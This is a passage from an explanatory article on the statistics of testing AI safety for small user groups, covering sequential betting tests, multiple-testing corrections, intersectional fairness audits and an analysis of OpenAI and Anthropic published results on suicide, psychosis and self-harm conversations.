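After each answer, the test updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the next question to provide the most information about that ability. A question's information is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. On three of the eight benchmarks, the error with ten questions chosen this way was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random ones. By 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

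This works because the researchers already have many other models' answers to each question. Like a pooled estimate, the result depends on the new model resembling the others, and it also depends on scores varying a lot between models. In a related test with 25 fixed questions, the typical error in the estimated score for refusing harmful requests was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is precise enough to tell many models apart, but far too imprecise to show that a harm rate is below 1%.

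The method also avoids the questions that matter most for rare failures. A question that a model fails once in 1,000 attempts provides about 1/250 as much information as one it fails half the time, if both have the same discrimination. The researchers also removed questions on which all models did equally well or badly, and collected only one answer per question, with the models' randomness set to zero. A rare failure therefore had little chance of appearing in the data.

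Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, report similar savings on six benchmarks, but they aimed to reproduce the ranking of models, and even the top-ranked model can exceed a limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a shortened test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Developers can use their method to detect with a short test that a new version has changed, and then run a larger test.

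### Looking at the results more than once

Developers rarely wait until the end of a test to look at the results. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe groups at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops if the difference is significant. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14%, not 5%. With ten looks, it is about 19%. If the developer plans five looks in advance, testing at the 1% level each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to look whenever new results arrive.

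An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often the developer checks the results or when they stop testing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, explains the idea as a bet against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 1%, and the developer bets that it is really 0.1%. The developer starts with a stake of 1. After each case, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at a rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%:

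- safe case: 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.0091
- failure: 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the developer loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its original size is at most 1 in 20, so the developer can claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence as soon as that happens.

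This takes 332 safe cases in a row, 33 more than the fixed-size test, but a failure cuts the stake to a tenth instead of ending the test. The developer can recover that loss with about 254 more safe cases. One failure raises the total to 587 cases, compared with 473 for a fixed test that allows one failure from the start. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the developer will eventually pass, after an average of about 445 cases.

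A bad choice of bet can be expensive:

| Bet | Safe cases needed if none fails | Extra safe cases per failure | If the true rate is 0.1% | If the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 | Passes after about 445 cases on average | Passes about half the time, otherwise never |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 | Passes after about 690 cases on average | Passes after about 1,940 cases on average |

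A developer who is unsure which bet to choose can put half the stake on each. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that averages of such bets are also valid. The combined bet needs 387 safe cases in a row. The developer has to choose the bet before seeing the results it applies to, because otherwise the developer could always pick a winning bet.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that a test can match the power of a fixed-size test only if it doesn't allow early stopping. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) cites work showing that some fixed-size tests can be monitored continuously without losing power. These statements are compatible if early stopping means stopping before the final verdict is certain. In a zero-failure test with 299 cases, for example, the developer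 can stop at the first failure without losing power, because the test has already failed, but can't declare success after 250 cases.

Betting also suits the search for the worst group. Each group gets its own stake, and the algorithm can leave a group and return to it later without invalidating that group's test. It can use past results to decide which group to test next, as long as it draws each new case at random from the chosen group.

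### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer can reverse the bet. The null hypothesis is now that the harm rate is at most 1%, and the developer bets that it has risen to 3%. Each failure triples the stake, and each safe case reduces it by about 2%. If the developer raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues.

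But a long safe period can make this monitor slow to detect a later rise in harm. If 1,000 cases contain one failure, only a few billionths of the stake remain. If the harm rate then rises to 3%, the developer needs about 1,700 more cases on average to raise the alarm. The developer can avoid this delay by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so the guarantee can only limit how often they occur. If the alarm threshold is 10,000 instead of 20, false alarms are at least 10,000 cases apart on average when the harm rate is within the limit.

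With this rule, the monitor detects a rise to 3% after fewer than 800 cases on average. A developer who grades 40 conversations a week from a small group might need up to 20 weeks to detect it. Detecting a jump to 20% would take only about 50 cases, or little more than a week. Monitoring can therefore catch a severe failure in a small group quickly, but a moderate one may harm people for months before it is detected.

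Each update to the system also resets the evidence, because the stake that the developer built up on the old version doesn't apply to the new one. A developer who updates every month may therefore never collect enough cases to claim a low harm rate for a small group. The developer can still keep the alarm running across updates, because the alarm only tests whether the rate has risen above the limit.

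The same approach can test whether a deployed model treats two groups differently. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a sequential test for this that works even if results from the groups arrive at different times. This matters for a small group, which may supply one case for every thousand from other users.

Some outcomes become known only long after the conversation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers systems that make risk decisions, suggests monitoring indirect signals until the true outcomes are known. For a chat assistant, the signal might be a grader's verdict on the conversation, and the outcome might be whether the user stopped taking medication. The 5% limit on false alarms would then apply to the grader's verdicts, and the developer would still have to check how well those verdicts predict harm to users.

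## Testing many groups at once

A monitor with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm may be good enough for one group. A developer who runs it for 200 groups could get ten false alarms even if every group is safe, and just a few attributes can divide users into far more than 200 groups.

### How quickly groups multiply

Suppose a developer records the age band, language, region, topic and emotional state for each conversation. If each attribute has four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The total rises to 3,124 if we also count broader groups, such as "teenagers" or "teenagers in distress", using a formula from *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* counts 2,592 combinations for an audit in Europe that covers three yes/no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, but not age.

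Testing one attribute at a time takes much less work but can miss severe failures. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of each sex and half of each race. It therefore looks fair on both attributes, even though it never approves a Black woman or a white man.

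Testing the finest combinations also covers the broader groups, at least when the claim is a limit on the harm rate. A broad group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so if the rate is below 1% in all 1,024 combinations, it is also below 1% in the other 2,100 groups.

### False alarms among safe groups

If 200 groups are all safe and the developer tests each at the 5% level, about ten will look unsafe by chance. The number is somewhat lower when harms are rare and groups are small, because failures come in whole numbers and an exact test then raises false alarms less than 5% of the time.

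Now suppose that ten of the 200 groups are unsafe and that each test has 50% power. The developer gets about five true alarms and 9.5 false ones (5% of the 190 safe groups). Nearly two-thirds of the alarms are false, and the tests miss the other five unsafe groups.

The usual corrections use *p-values*. Here, a group's p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the group's harm rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the group is unsafe.

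The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 200 groups it flags a group only if its p-value is below 0.025%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, because the separate chances can't add up to more than that. Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer groups. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/200, the next with 5%/199 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

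Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It also sorts the p-values, but compares the k-th smallest with k times 5%/200. It finds the largest k that meets this condition and flags the first k groups. With only five groups, the three methods use these cut-offs:

| Group | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
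|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags only group A, Holm flags A and B, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags A to D.

Bonferroni and Holm suit a developer who must be able to defend every group it flags, for instance before announcing that a product endangers a named group. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing groups to investigate, when a few unnecessary investigations would do little harm.

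All three reduce power. The next table shows the average number of alarms for the 200 groups, using a normal approximation. The last two columns show the results if the developer collects 4.5 times as many cases, the increase needed to bring Bonferroni's power back to 50%.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | True alarms, 4.5 times the cases | False alarms, 4.5 times the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
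| No correction | 5 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |

With the original data, Bonferroni misses all ten unsafe groups about 71% of the time. Holm does hardly any better, because its cut-offs stay close to Bonferroni's when it flags only a few of the 200 groups. More data helps both methods detect unsafe groups, but it doesn't reduce the uncorrected test's average of 9.5 false alarms.

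Severe failures are more likely than mild ones to still be detected after a correction. Suppose the limit is 1% and a group has 20 conversations. Two failures trigger an alarm without a correction, but a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups raises the threshold to four. A group with a harm rate of 20% reaches two failures 93% of the time and four failures 59% of the time.

Shrinkage also reduces false alarms but, as described earlier, it can hide a group that really is unusual.

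### Flagging groups in a court's risk tool

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, by the statisticians John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, applies a stricter standard to certificates of safety than to warnings, because a false certificate does more damage than a false warning. The method controls the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for warnings it controls only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of warnings that are false.

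The warning method was applied to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The data covered 6,781 people in about 50 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. A false positive was a person whom COMPAS rated high-risk but who did not reoffend within two years. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, the method searched for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate among Black defendants. The new analysis traced this to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25.

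Overlapping groups can be a problem for Benjamini–Hochberg, but Cherian and Candès prove that it still works in large samples if each outcome is a yes or no, as a harm verdict is, and the comparison rate is known. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* proves a similar result for its own test, but only for groups that don't overlap. It also offers a more sensitive test for early warnings, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms near the tolerance. A developer could use that test to choose what to investigate, and a stricter one before accusing anyone of a violation.

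### Claiming that every group is below the limit

For the claim "no group exceeds 1%", the null hypothesis is instead that at least one group exceeds the limit. The developer makes the claim only if every group passes its own test at the 5% level.

If a developer claims that all groups are safe only when every group passes its own test at the 5% level, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose one of 20 groups is over the limit. The developer makes a false claim only if that group passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing the other 19 groups can't raise that chance, because each test can only block the claim. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

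*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* uses the same idea in its "pessimist's" test, which presumes unfairness. The paper leaves multiple testing aside but suggests a Bonferroni correction if membership in the groups is independent. That correction is valid even without independence, and the pessimist's test doesn't need it.

The price is power. If 20 safe groups each have a 90% chance of passing, and their results are independent, all 20 pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The zero-failure test does far worse. This table assumes that every group has a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit:

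| Cases per group and failures allowed | One group passes | All 20 groups pass |
|---|---|---|
| 299, none | 74% | 0.3% |
| 473, one | 92% | 18% |
| 628, two | 97% | 59% |
| 773, three | 99% | 85% |

A developer who wants a good chance of making the claim therefore needs about 773 cases per group, or 15,460 in total, although each test is no stricter than it would be for a single group.

If 19 groups pass and one fails, the guarantee above does not support a claim that the 19 are safe. It covers only the claim about all 20, and the developer would be choosing the new claim after seeing the results. Any of the 19 passes could be a mistake, so a list of groups that passed needs a correction for multiple testing. Holm's method suits this task well because most groups should pass, and its cut-offs become easier to meet with each group that passes.

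The largest of the 20 separate upper bounds is also a valid 95% upper bound on the worst group's harm rate, without any correction, because it can be too low only if the worst group's own bound is too low. If 19 groups have upper bounds of 0.8% and one has 3%, the developer can say with 95% confidence that no group's harm rate exceeds 3%.

### A separate bound for every group

Many readers will want the figure for a particular group. A school might look up teenagers, and a clinic might look up people with psychosis. Simultaneous bounds let readers pick any group they like, because all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

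The simplest way to get them is to apply Bonferroni to the exact upper bound. With m groups, each bound has an error rate of 5%/m. If no case fails, the number of cases needed to rule out a harm rate h is:

n = ln(0.05/m) / ln(1 − h) ≈ (3 + ln m) / h

The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, so the cost per group grows slowly. At a 1% limit:

| Groups | Cases per group if none fails | Total cases |
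|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 20 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 |

With the correction, going from 20 groups to 1,000 raises the number of cases needed per group by only 389, to 986. But the developer still has to find almost a million cases in total, and many of the groups may not have 986 members.

Bonferroni is wasteful when groups overlap. "Teenagers" and "teenagers in distress" share many conversations, so their bounds tend to be wrong at the same time, while Bonferroni allows for the possibility that they are always wrong at different times. Cherian and Candès account for the overlap with the *bootstrap*, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing new datasets from the existing one. For an upper bound on each group's harm rate, the procedure is:

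1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats.
2. For each group, calculate how far its harm rate in the new dataset falls below its rate in the original.
3. Scale these errors for group size and record the largest.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded errors.

The developer then rescales this percentile to each group's size and adds it to the group's observed rate to get an upper bound. Because the percentile describes the largest error across all groups, the bounds hold for all groups at once.

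In its first form, the method gave useless bounds for all but the largest groups. The revised form gives bounds of a sensible width, but only for groups above a minimum share of the test data, which is 1% in the paper's simulations. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the test data, the formula gives a margin about 32 times (10^1.5) as wide as it would be without that minimum. A developer can avoid this by oversampling the group in the test data.

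The guarantee also holds only in large samples. In one set of simulations, the revised bounds should all have held at once 90% of the time, but they did so 81% of the time with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600. The error rate at 200 cases was almost twice the intended 10%, though the paper calls the gap at small sample sizes minimal. The problem is worse for rare harms. If no case in the data fails, no case in any new dataset drawn from it will fail either, so every upper bound is zero. For a test with few or no failures, the exact bound with Bonferroni is safer.

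### Groups found by searching the data

So far the developer has chosen the groups before seeing the results. A developer who searches the results for groups with many failures will always find some. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. Likewise, the group "everyone the assistant failed" has a harm rate of 100% by definition.

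Less obvious versions of this mistake are common. Suppose the harm rate is 2% in all 1,024 groups and the developer has ten conversations from each. On average, about 17 groups will have at least two failures, and more often than not at least one will have three or more, an observed rate of at least 30%. If a report named the worst group and gave its rate, that group's high rate would be due entirely to chance. Ten new conversations from the same group would produce 0.2 failures on average.

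As with the adaptive search for the worst group, the remedy is to test the suspect groups on fresh data. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data in two. The developer can fit a regression tree on the first part. This algorithm repeatedly divides cases by whichever attribute best separates high failure rates from low ones, and each final branch becomes a group. The developer then uses the second part to check whether a group's high failure rate was real, and needs to correct only for the groups tested there, perhaps 17 instead of 1,024.

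This check uses up part of the data, and it does not show whether the groups that the search did not select are safe. The automatically identified clusters of X-rays and skin images described earlier need the same check on new data.

A developer who fixes the whole family of possible groups in advance can use simultaneous bounds instead of collecting fresh data, because the bounds cover every group in the family, including whichever one looks worst. The family can even be infinite, as long as its groups follow simple rules, such as "all users between two ages", and can't single out an arbitrary set of individuals. In a simulation, Cherian and Candès bounded a model's success rate on 1,275 overlapping intervals at once. The model was meant to succeed 90% of the time, and they could say with 95% confidence that it succeeded at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1.

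A large family of groups can also be hard to search, since 30 yes/no attributes give over a billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, even when groups are defined by simple combinations of attributes. They also showed that ordinary machine-learning methods can do the search in practice, and used them on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

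### Weighting a disparity by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each group's disparity by its share of the population:

weighted disparity = p × |group's rate − overall rate|

A system passes if this number is below a tolerance γ for every group. They argue that some allowance like this is necessary because nobody can accurately estimate the rate in a tiny group. Multiplying by a small share also shrinks the estimation error, so a single margin of error can cover every group.

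However, the group's real disparity shrinks by the same factor. In the example at the start, 0.1% of conversations came from a group with a harm rate of 20%, compared with 0.22% overall, so the weighted disparity is about 0.02 percentage points. A group containing half of all conversations would get a higher figure, 0.025 points, if its rate were 0.05 points above the average. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the measure may not protect small groups even when they are treated very unfairly.

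*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that if γ is 1%, a system can fail every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, and nobody else, without violating the standard. The paper argues that this breaks a minimal rule of justice, which is that the standard should not be lower for groups that are already disadvantaged.

It also describes an incentive against collecting more data from small groups. Suppose a model's accuracy is 15% for one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.007. If the auditor collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted disparity rises to 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as 0.014), although the model treats the group no worse than before. In experiments, adding data from small groups raised the measured unfairness on two datasets, but the results on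 two others were less clear. An auditor can remove this incentive by weighting by the group's share of real users instead of its share of the data. The main objection still applies, because the group's share of real users is also small.

Multiplying the weighted figure by the number of conversations gives the number of extra failures in the group, about 198 per million conversations in the example. This helps a developer decide where a fix would prevent the most harm, but it can't show that a small group is safe. The weighted figure also doesn't work well as a filter for statistical noise. Ferrara and colleagues compared it with their own significance tests on COMPAS and census data, and no single value of γ separated the groups with significant disparities from the rest.

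### How finely to divide users

The argument for dividing users into small groups is that serious failures have gone unnoticed without it. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) cites a well-known study of commercial face recognition systems. The systems' error rates were at most 0.3% for white men, 7.1% for white women and 12.0% for Black men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women.

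A court has made the same mistake as people who test only one attribute at a time. In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which five Black women sued General Motors, alleging that it had hired no Black women before 1964. The company had employed white women and Black men, and the court rejected the claim because it combined race and sex discrimination.

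But it is unclear where to stop dividing users into groups. Kong describes a dilemma in which auditors either keep splitting groups into smaller ones without end or choose some groups arbitrarily, and so risk the gerrymandering they wanted to avoid. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes a similar point and adds that each intersection may need a large sample, which is hard to obtain.

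One approach, used in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025), is to monitor the broad groups and only those combinations of attributes that have enough cases. Members of a very small group then get some protection through the larger groups they belong to. But a broad group's average can hide problems in a small part of the group, just as an overall score can.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* instead applies the same standard to every group, whatever its size. The system must work well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all. In the pessimist's version, having little data on a group counts against the system.

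This is the right burden of proof for a safety claim, but it makes the result depend heavily on the smallest groups. The paper's experiments used the finest combinations of the protected attributes in each dataset. In one credit dataset, the worst group had two members, and the lower bound on its accuracy was 12%. The formula can also make the bound too high, because it uses the normal approximation. A group of two with no errors would have a lower bound of 100%. With exact bounds, no group that small could pass.

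The cost of fine division is easy to see with a fixed budget. Suppose a developer has 12,000 cases, spreads them evenly over the groups and finds no failures. The simultaneous upper bounds are:

| Groups | Cases per group | Upper bound for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 20 | 600 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 60 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 56% |

Testing all users as one group gives a low bound, but it applies only to the average user. With 1,000 groups, the bound for each group is so high that the developer can promise almost nothing about any of them. Most of this increase comes from having fewer cases per group. Even without a correction for testing many groups, the bound for a group with 12 cases would be 22%.

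Kong thinks the question is too narrow, as do Mirsch and colleagues. They argue that intersectionality is about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, and that a grid of attributes leaves out those causes. In the face recognition example, Kong points to datasets with few images of Black women and to companies that employ few Black women as developers. Splitting the test results more finely would reveal neither. Mirsch and colleagues want developers to involve the people affected and, in some cases, not to deploy a system at all.

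Measurement is still necessary despite this criticism, since it took error rates broken down by race and sex to expose the problem in face recognition. But the criticism suggests a better way to choose groups than crossing every recorded attribute with every other. If a developer knows that no clinician has reviewed the assistant's crisis responses in Swahili, it has more reason to spend 597 cases on "Swahili speakers in crisis" than on most of the other 1,023 combinations. The developer has to make that choice before looking at the results, and the remaining combinations stay untested.

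## What AI developers publish about vulnerable users

Some developers report separate results for a few vulnerable groups. OpenAI has done so for conversations that show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and Anthropic has done so for conversations with Claude about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Both give enough detail for outsiders to check how much their figures can prove, after working out some of the missing numbers.

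### OpenAI's percentage reductions

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how an update to GPT-5 had changed ChatGPT's responses in three kinds of conversation. OpenAI counted any response that did not fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, so not every failure would have harmed someone.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in failures, real traffic | Fall in failures, clinicians' reviews | Failure rate in automated test, before and after |
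|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% (677 cases) | 73%, 8% |
| Suicidal planning or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% (630 cases) | 23%, 9% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% (507 cases) | 50%, 3% |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model. The other two comparisons are with an earlier version of GPT-5, so the 39% and the 65% measure different changes.

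The main figure missing from what developers publish is the failure rate in real traffic. A 65% reduction could take that rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. In a service with 100 million weekly users, a group that makes up 0.15% of users has 150,000 people. If the failure rates were per user, 10,500 of those people would experience a failure each week at a rate of 7%, and 1,050 would at 0.7%.

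OpenAI reports failure rates for the automated test, but it chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The improvements in the test also differed in size from those in traffic. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% in the test and 65% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they fell by 61% in the test and 65% in traffic.

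A percentage fall in the failure rate stays about right even if a classifier wrongly flags many users whom ChatGPT almost never fails, because they dilute the old and new rates by the same factor. A grader's errors, however, can distort it. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good responses both times, a true fall from 2% to 0.4% (80%) will look like a fall from 3% to 1.4% (53%).

OpenAI gives case counts for the clinicians' results but no confidence intervals. The three counts add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses in total, so each count probably covers all the models compared, not just the new one. If half of the 677 responses on psychosis and mania came from each model, and GPT-4o failed in 50% of its half, the 95% interval for the 39% fall in failures runs from 26% to 50%. If GPT-4o failed in only 10% of its half, the interval runs from a 64% fall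 to a 3% rise, and the review wouldn't show that the update helped. The higher failure rate is more plausible for such difficult cases, but OpenAI should publish the actual rate.

Without the failure rate, the clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% is also hard to interpret, because two clinicians who each rejected a random 15% of responses would agree about 74% of the time. Experts outside OpenAI's review disagree too. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that experts rarely agree on which responses are safe.

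OpenAI gives no uncertainty intervals for its prevalence figures, although it says they may change materially as its methods improve. Its suicide figure for users (0.15%) counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages (0.05%) also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one of the three categories, so the share of users in at least one could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

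Even so, few companies give readers this much to check when they make safety claims. OpenAI disclosed how common the conversations are, how many responses clinicians read and how often the clinicians disagreed. It also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports baseline safety tests of the same update.

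### Anthropic's scores for suicide and self-harm

In December 2025, Anthropic described three tests of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. The first uses single messages, and the second uses longer conversations with a simulated user. In the third, Claude continues real conversations that users shared through a feedback button and that older models sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 98.6% of cases in the first test, 86% in the second and 91% in the third. A chart shows 95% confidence intervals for the simulated conversations, but the post doesn't include the number of these conversations.

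The post originally reported 70% instead of 91%. Anthropic explained in February 2026, in a footnote to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, that the 70% came from an earlier version of the model. Testing the wrong version more than tripled the apparent failure rate, from 9% to 30%, and a confidence interval does not account for that kind of error.

A *system card* is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives most results both for the model alone, as other companies can use it through Anthropic's developer interface, and for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. On claude.ai, a *system prompt* (instructions that the model reads before every conversation) tells Claude how to handle sensitive topics.

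Given single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.30% (± 0.34%) of the time without a system prompt and 100% of the time on claude.ai. The scores for longer simulated conversations were much lower:

| Model | Appropriate on claude.ai | Appropriate without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94% (± 7%) | 60% (± 14%) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (± 14%) |
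| Mythos 5 | not offered | 54% (± 14%) |
| Opus 5 | 90% (± 9%) | 69% (± 9%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% (± 6%) | 63% (± 10%) |

A conversation counts toward the 60% only if Fable 5.1 behaves appropriately throughout, so the model didn't necessarily encourage suicide in the other 40%. The weaknesses that Anthropic's experts describe are subtler. For example, the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, in responses that otherwise discouraged it and suggested getting help from other people. The tests also left out some safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

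Still, few developers would volunteer a score of 60% on suicide. Publishing the score warns companies that build on the model that it may not behave as it does on claude.ai. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures describe the previous version.

### How many conversations are behind a score

The card's sections on child safety and mental health don't define the "±" or give the number of conversations in the suicide test. Readers can work out both fairly well from the scores. The calculations below are not Anthropic's own.

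If the ± is an ordinary 95% interval and the conversations are independent, the number of conversations is:

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / (margin)²

Here s is the score. For Fable 5's 58% (± 14%), the formula gives 3.84 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 0.14², or about 48. The published margin is rounded, so any whole number from 45 to 51 is consistent with it.

The true number of conversations is probably 50. Each conversation would then be worth two percentage points, so every score would be an even number, and all the scores for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are even. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have odd-numbered scores without a system prompt, but their margins of error imply 90 to 100 conversations. That is consistent with 50 because Anthropic pools results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both, which would double the count. The Fable and Mythos models always reason, so they have only one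 set of results.

The 50 conversations in the September suicide test probably came from far fewer scenarios. In its February card, Anthropic said it had 98 test cases across ten areas of risk and ran each one ten times. If it also ran each case ten times in September, the suicide test had five scenarios.

A margin of 14 points is reasonable for a claim about those five scenarios but too small for a claim about suicidal users in general, because ten runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the 50 conversations would provide as much information as about nine independent ones, and the margin on Fable 5.1's 60% would grow to about 32 points.

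The margins also show that Anthropic used the simple normal formula, or something close to it. For Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, the 7-point margin extends the 94% result to 101%, which is impossible. With the exact method, three failures in 50 independent conversations give an upper bound of 14.8% on the failure rate.

### Scores of 100%

Anthropic gives no margin for a score of 100%, presumably because the simple formula returns zero. Some of these scores are strong evidence and others are weak, but they look identical in the tables. The case counts here are estimates from the margins for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, and assume that the tests on claude.ai were the same size:

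| Result on claude.ai | Estimated cases | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, single messages on suicide and self-harm | 2,300 | 0.13% |
| Fable 5.1, longer conversations on child safety | 140 | 2.1% |
| Fable 5, longer conversations on suicide and self-harm | 50 | 5.8% |

All three bounds assume that the cases are independent. If the 50 conversations came from five scenarios, the last bound would be about 19% with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, and 45% if all runs of a scenario had the same outcome. Even if none of the five scenarios led to a failure, many others still could.

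Fable 5's perfect score is also new. In June, Anthropic reported a score of 96% (± 6%) for the same model on claude.ai, and it repeated that figure in July in its card for Opus 5. With 50 conversations, 96% means two failures. A system that fails 4% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 50 independent conversations without a failure, so the rise to 100% may be luck. The September card includes no margin of error for the perfect score and no sign that the earlier test had found failures.

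Changes to the tests can change a model's score more than chance does. Across all harmful single-message requests, Fable 5's failure rate on claude.ai was 1.49% in the June card and 0.46% in the September card, a difference of about seven times the June margin of error. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations. It is therefore reasonable to compare models within one card, but not across cards.

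### Comparing each model with the last

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's performance on suicide and self-harm as comparable to Mythos 5's. In the longer conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%. With 50 independent conversations per model, a comparison has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 27 points. The test could easily have missed a 15-point drop, so it doesn't show that the two models are about equally safe.

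Anthropic's tables show that Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on risky single messages about disordered eating, although the text says the two models performed comparably. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 95.69% (± 0.96%) of these messages, compared with 97.88% (± 0.66%) for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 therefore failed about twice as often (4.3% compared with 2.1%). If the margins are 95% intervals, the gap is 3.7 standard errors, and it would still be statistically significant if the effective sample size were only a third of the number of cases.

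Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic lists disordered eating as one reason Fable 5.1 scored lower overall than Opus 5. The claude.ai system prompt removes most of the problem. With it, Fable 5.1 failed in 0.57% of cases and Fable 5 in 0.36%, a difference that chance could explain. The most exposed people are users of apps, such as diet or fitness apps, that are built on the model without similar instructions.

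Anthropic can run much larger tests when it generates the prompts automatically. For the February card, it produced 5,000 harmful prompts in English for each of 14 policy areas. With these 70,000 prompts, it could tell a score of 99.18% from one of 99.28%, though its reviewers thought the gap made no practical difference to safety. The same card reports a score of 82% (± 11%) for longer conversations about suicide, which implies fewer than 50 conversations by the simple formula. Longer conversations cost more to run and grade, but Anthropic used the smaller test where models failed more often.

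### Which users the tests cover

Anthropic's child safety tests mostly cover people who might harm children, such as someone who asks about grooming tactics under the pretext of research, rather than children who use the assistant. A score of 100% on these tests therefore doesn't measure how often Claude's answers harm 14-year-olds who ask about dieting. Claude.ai is only open to adults, and companies that offer Claude to minors have to add their own safeguards.

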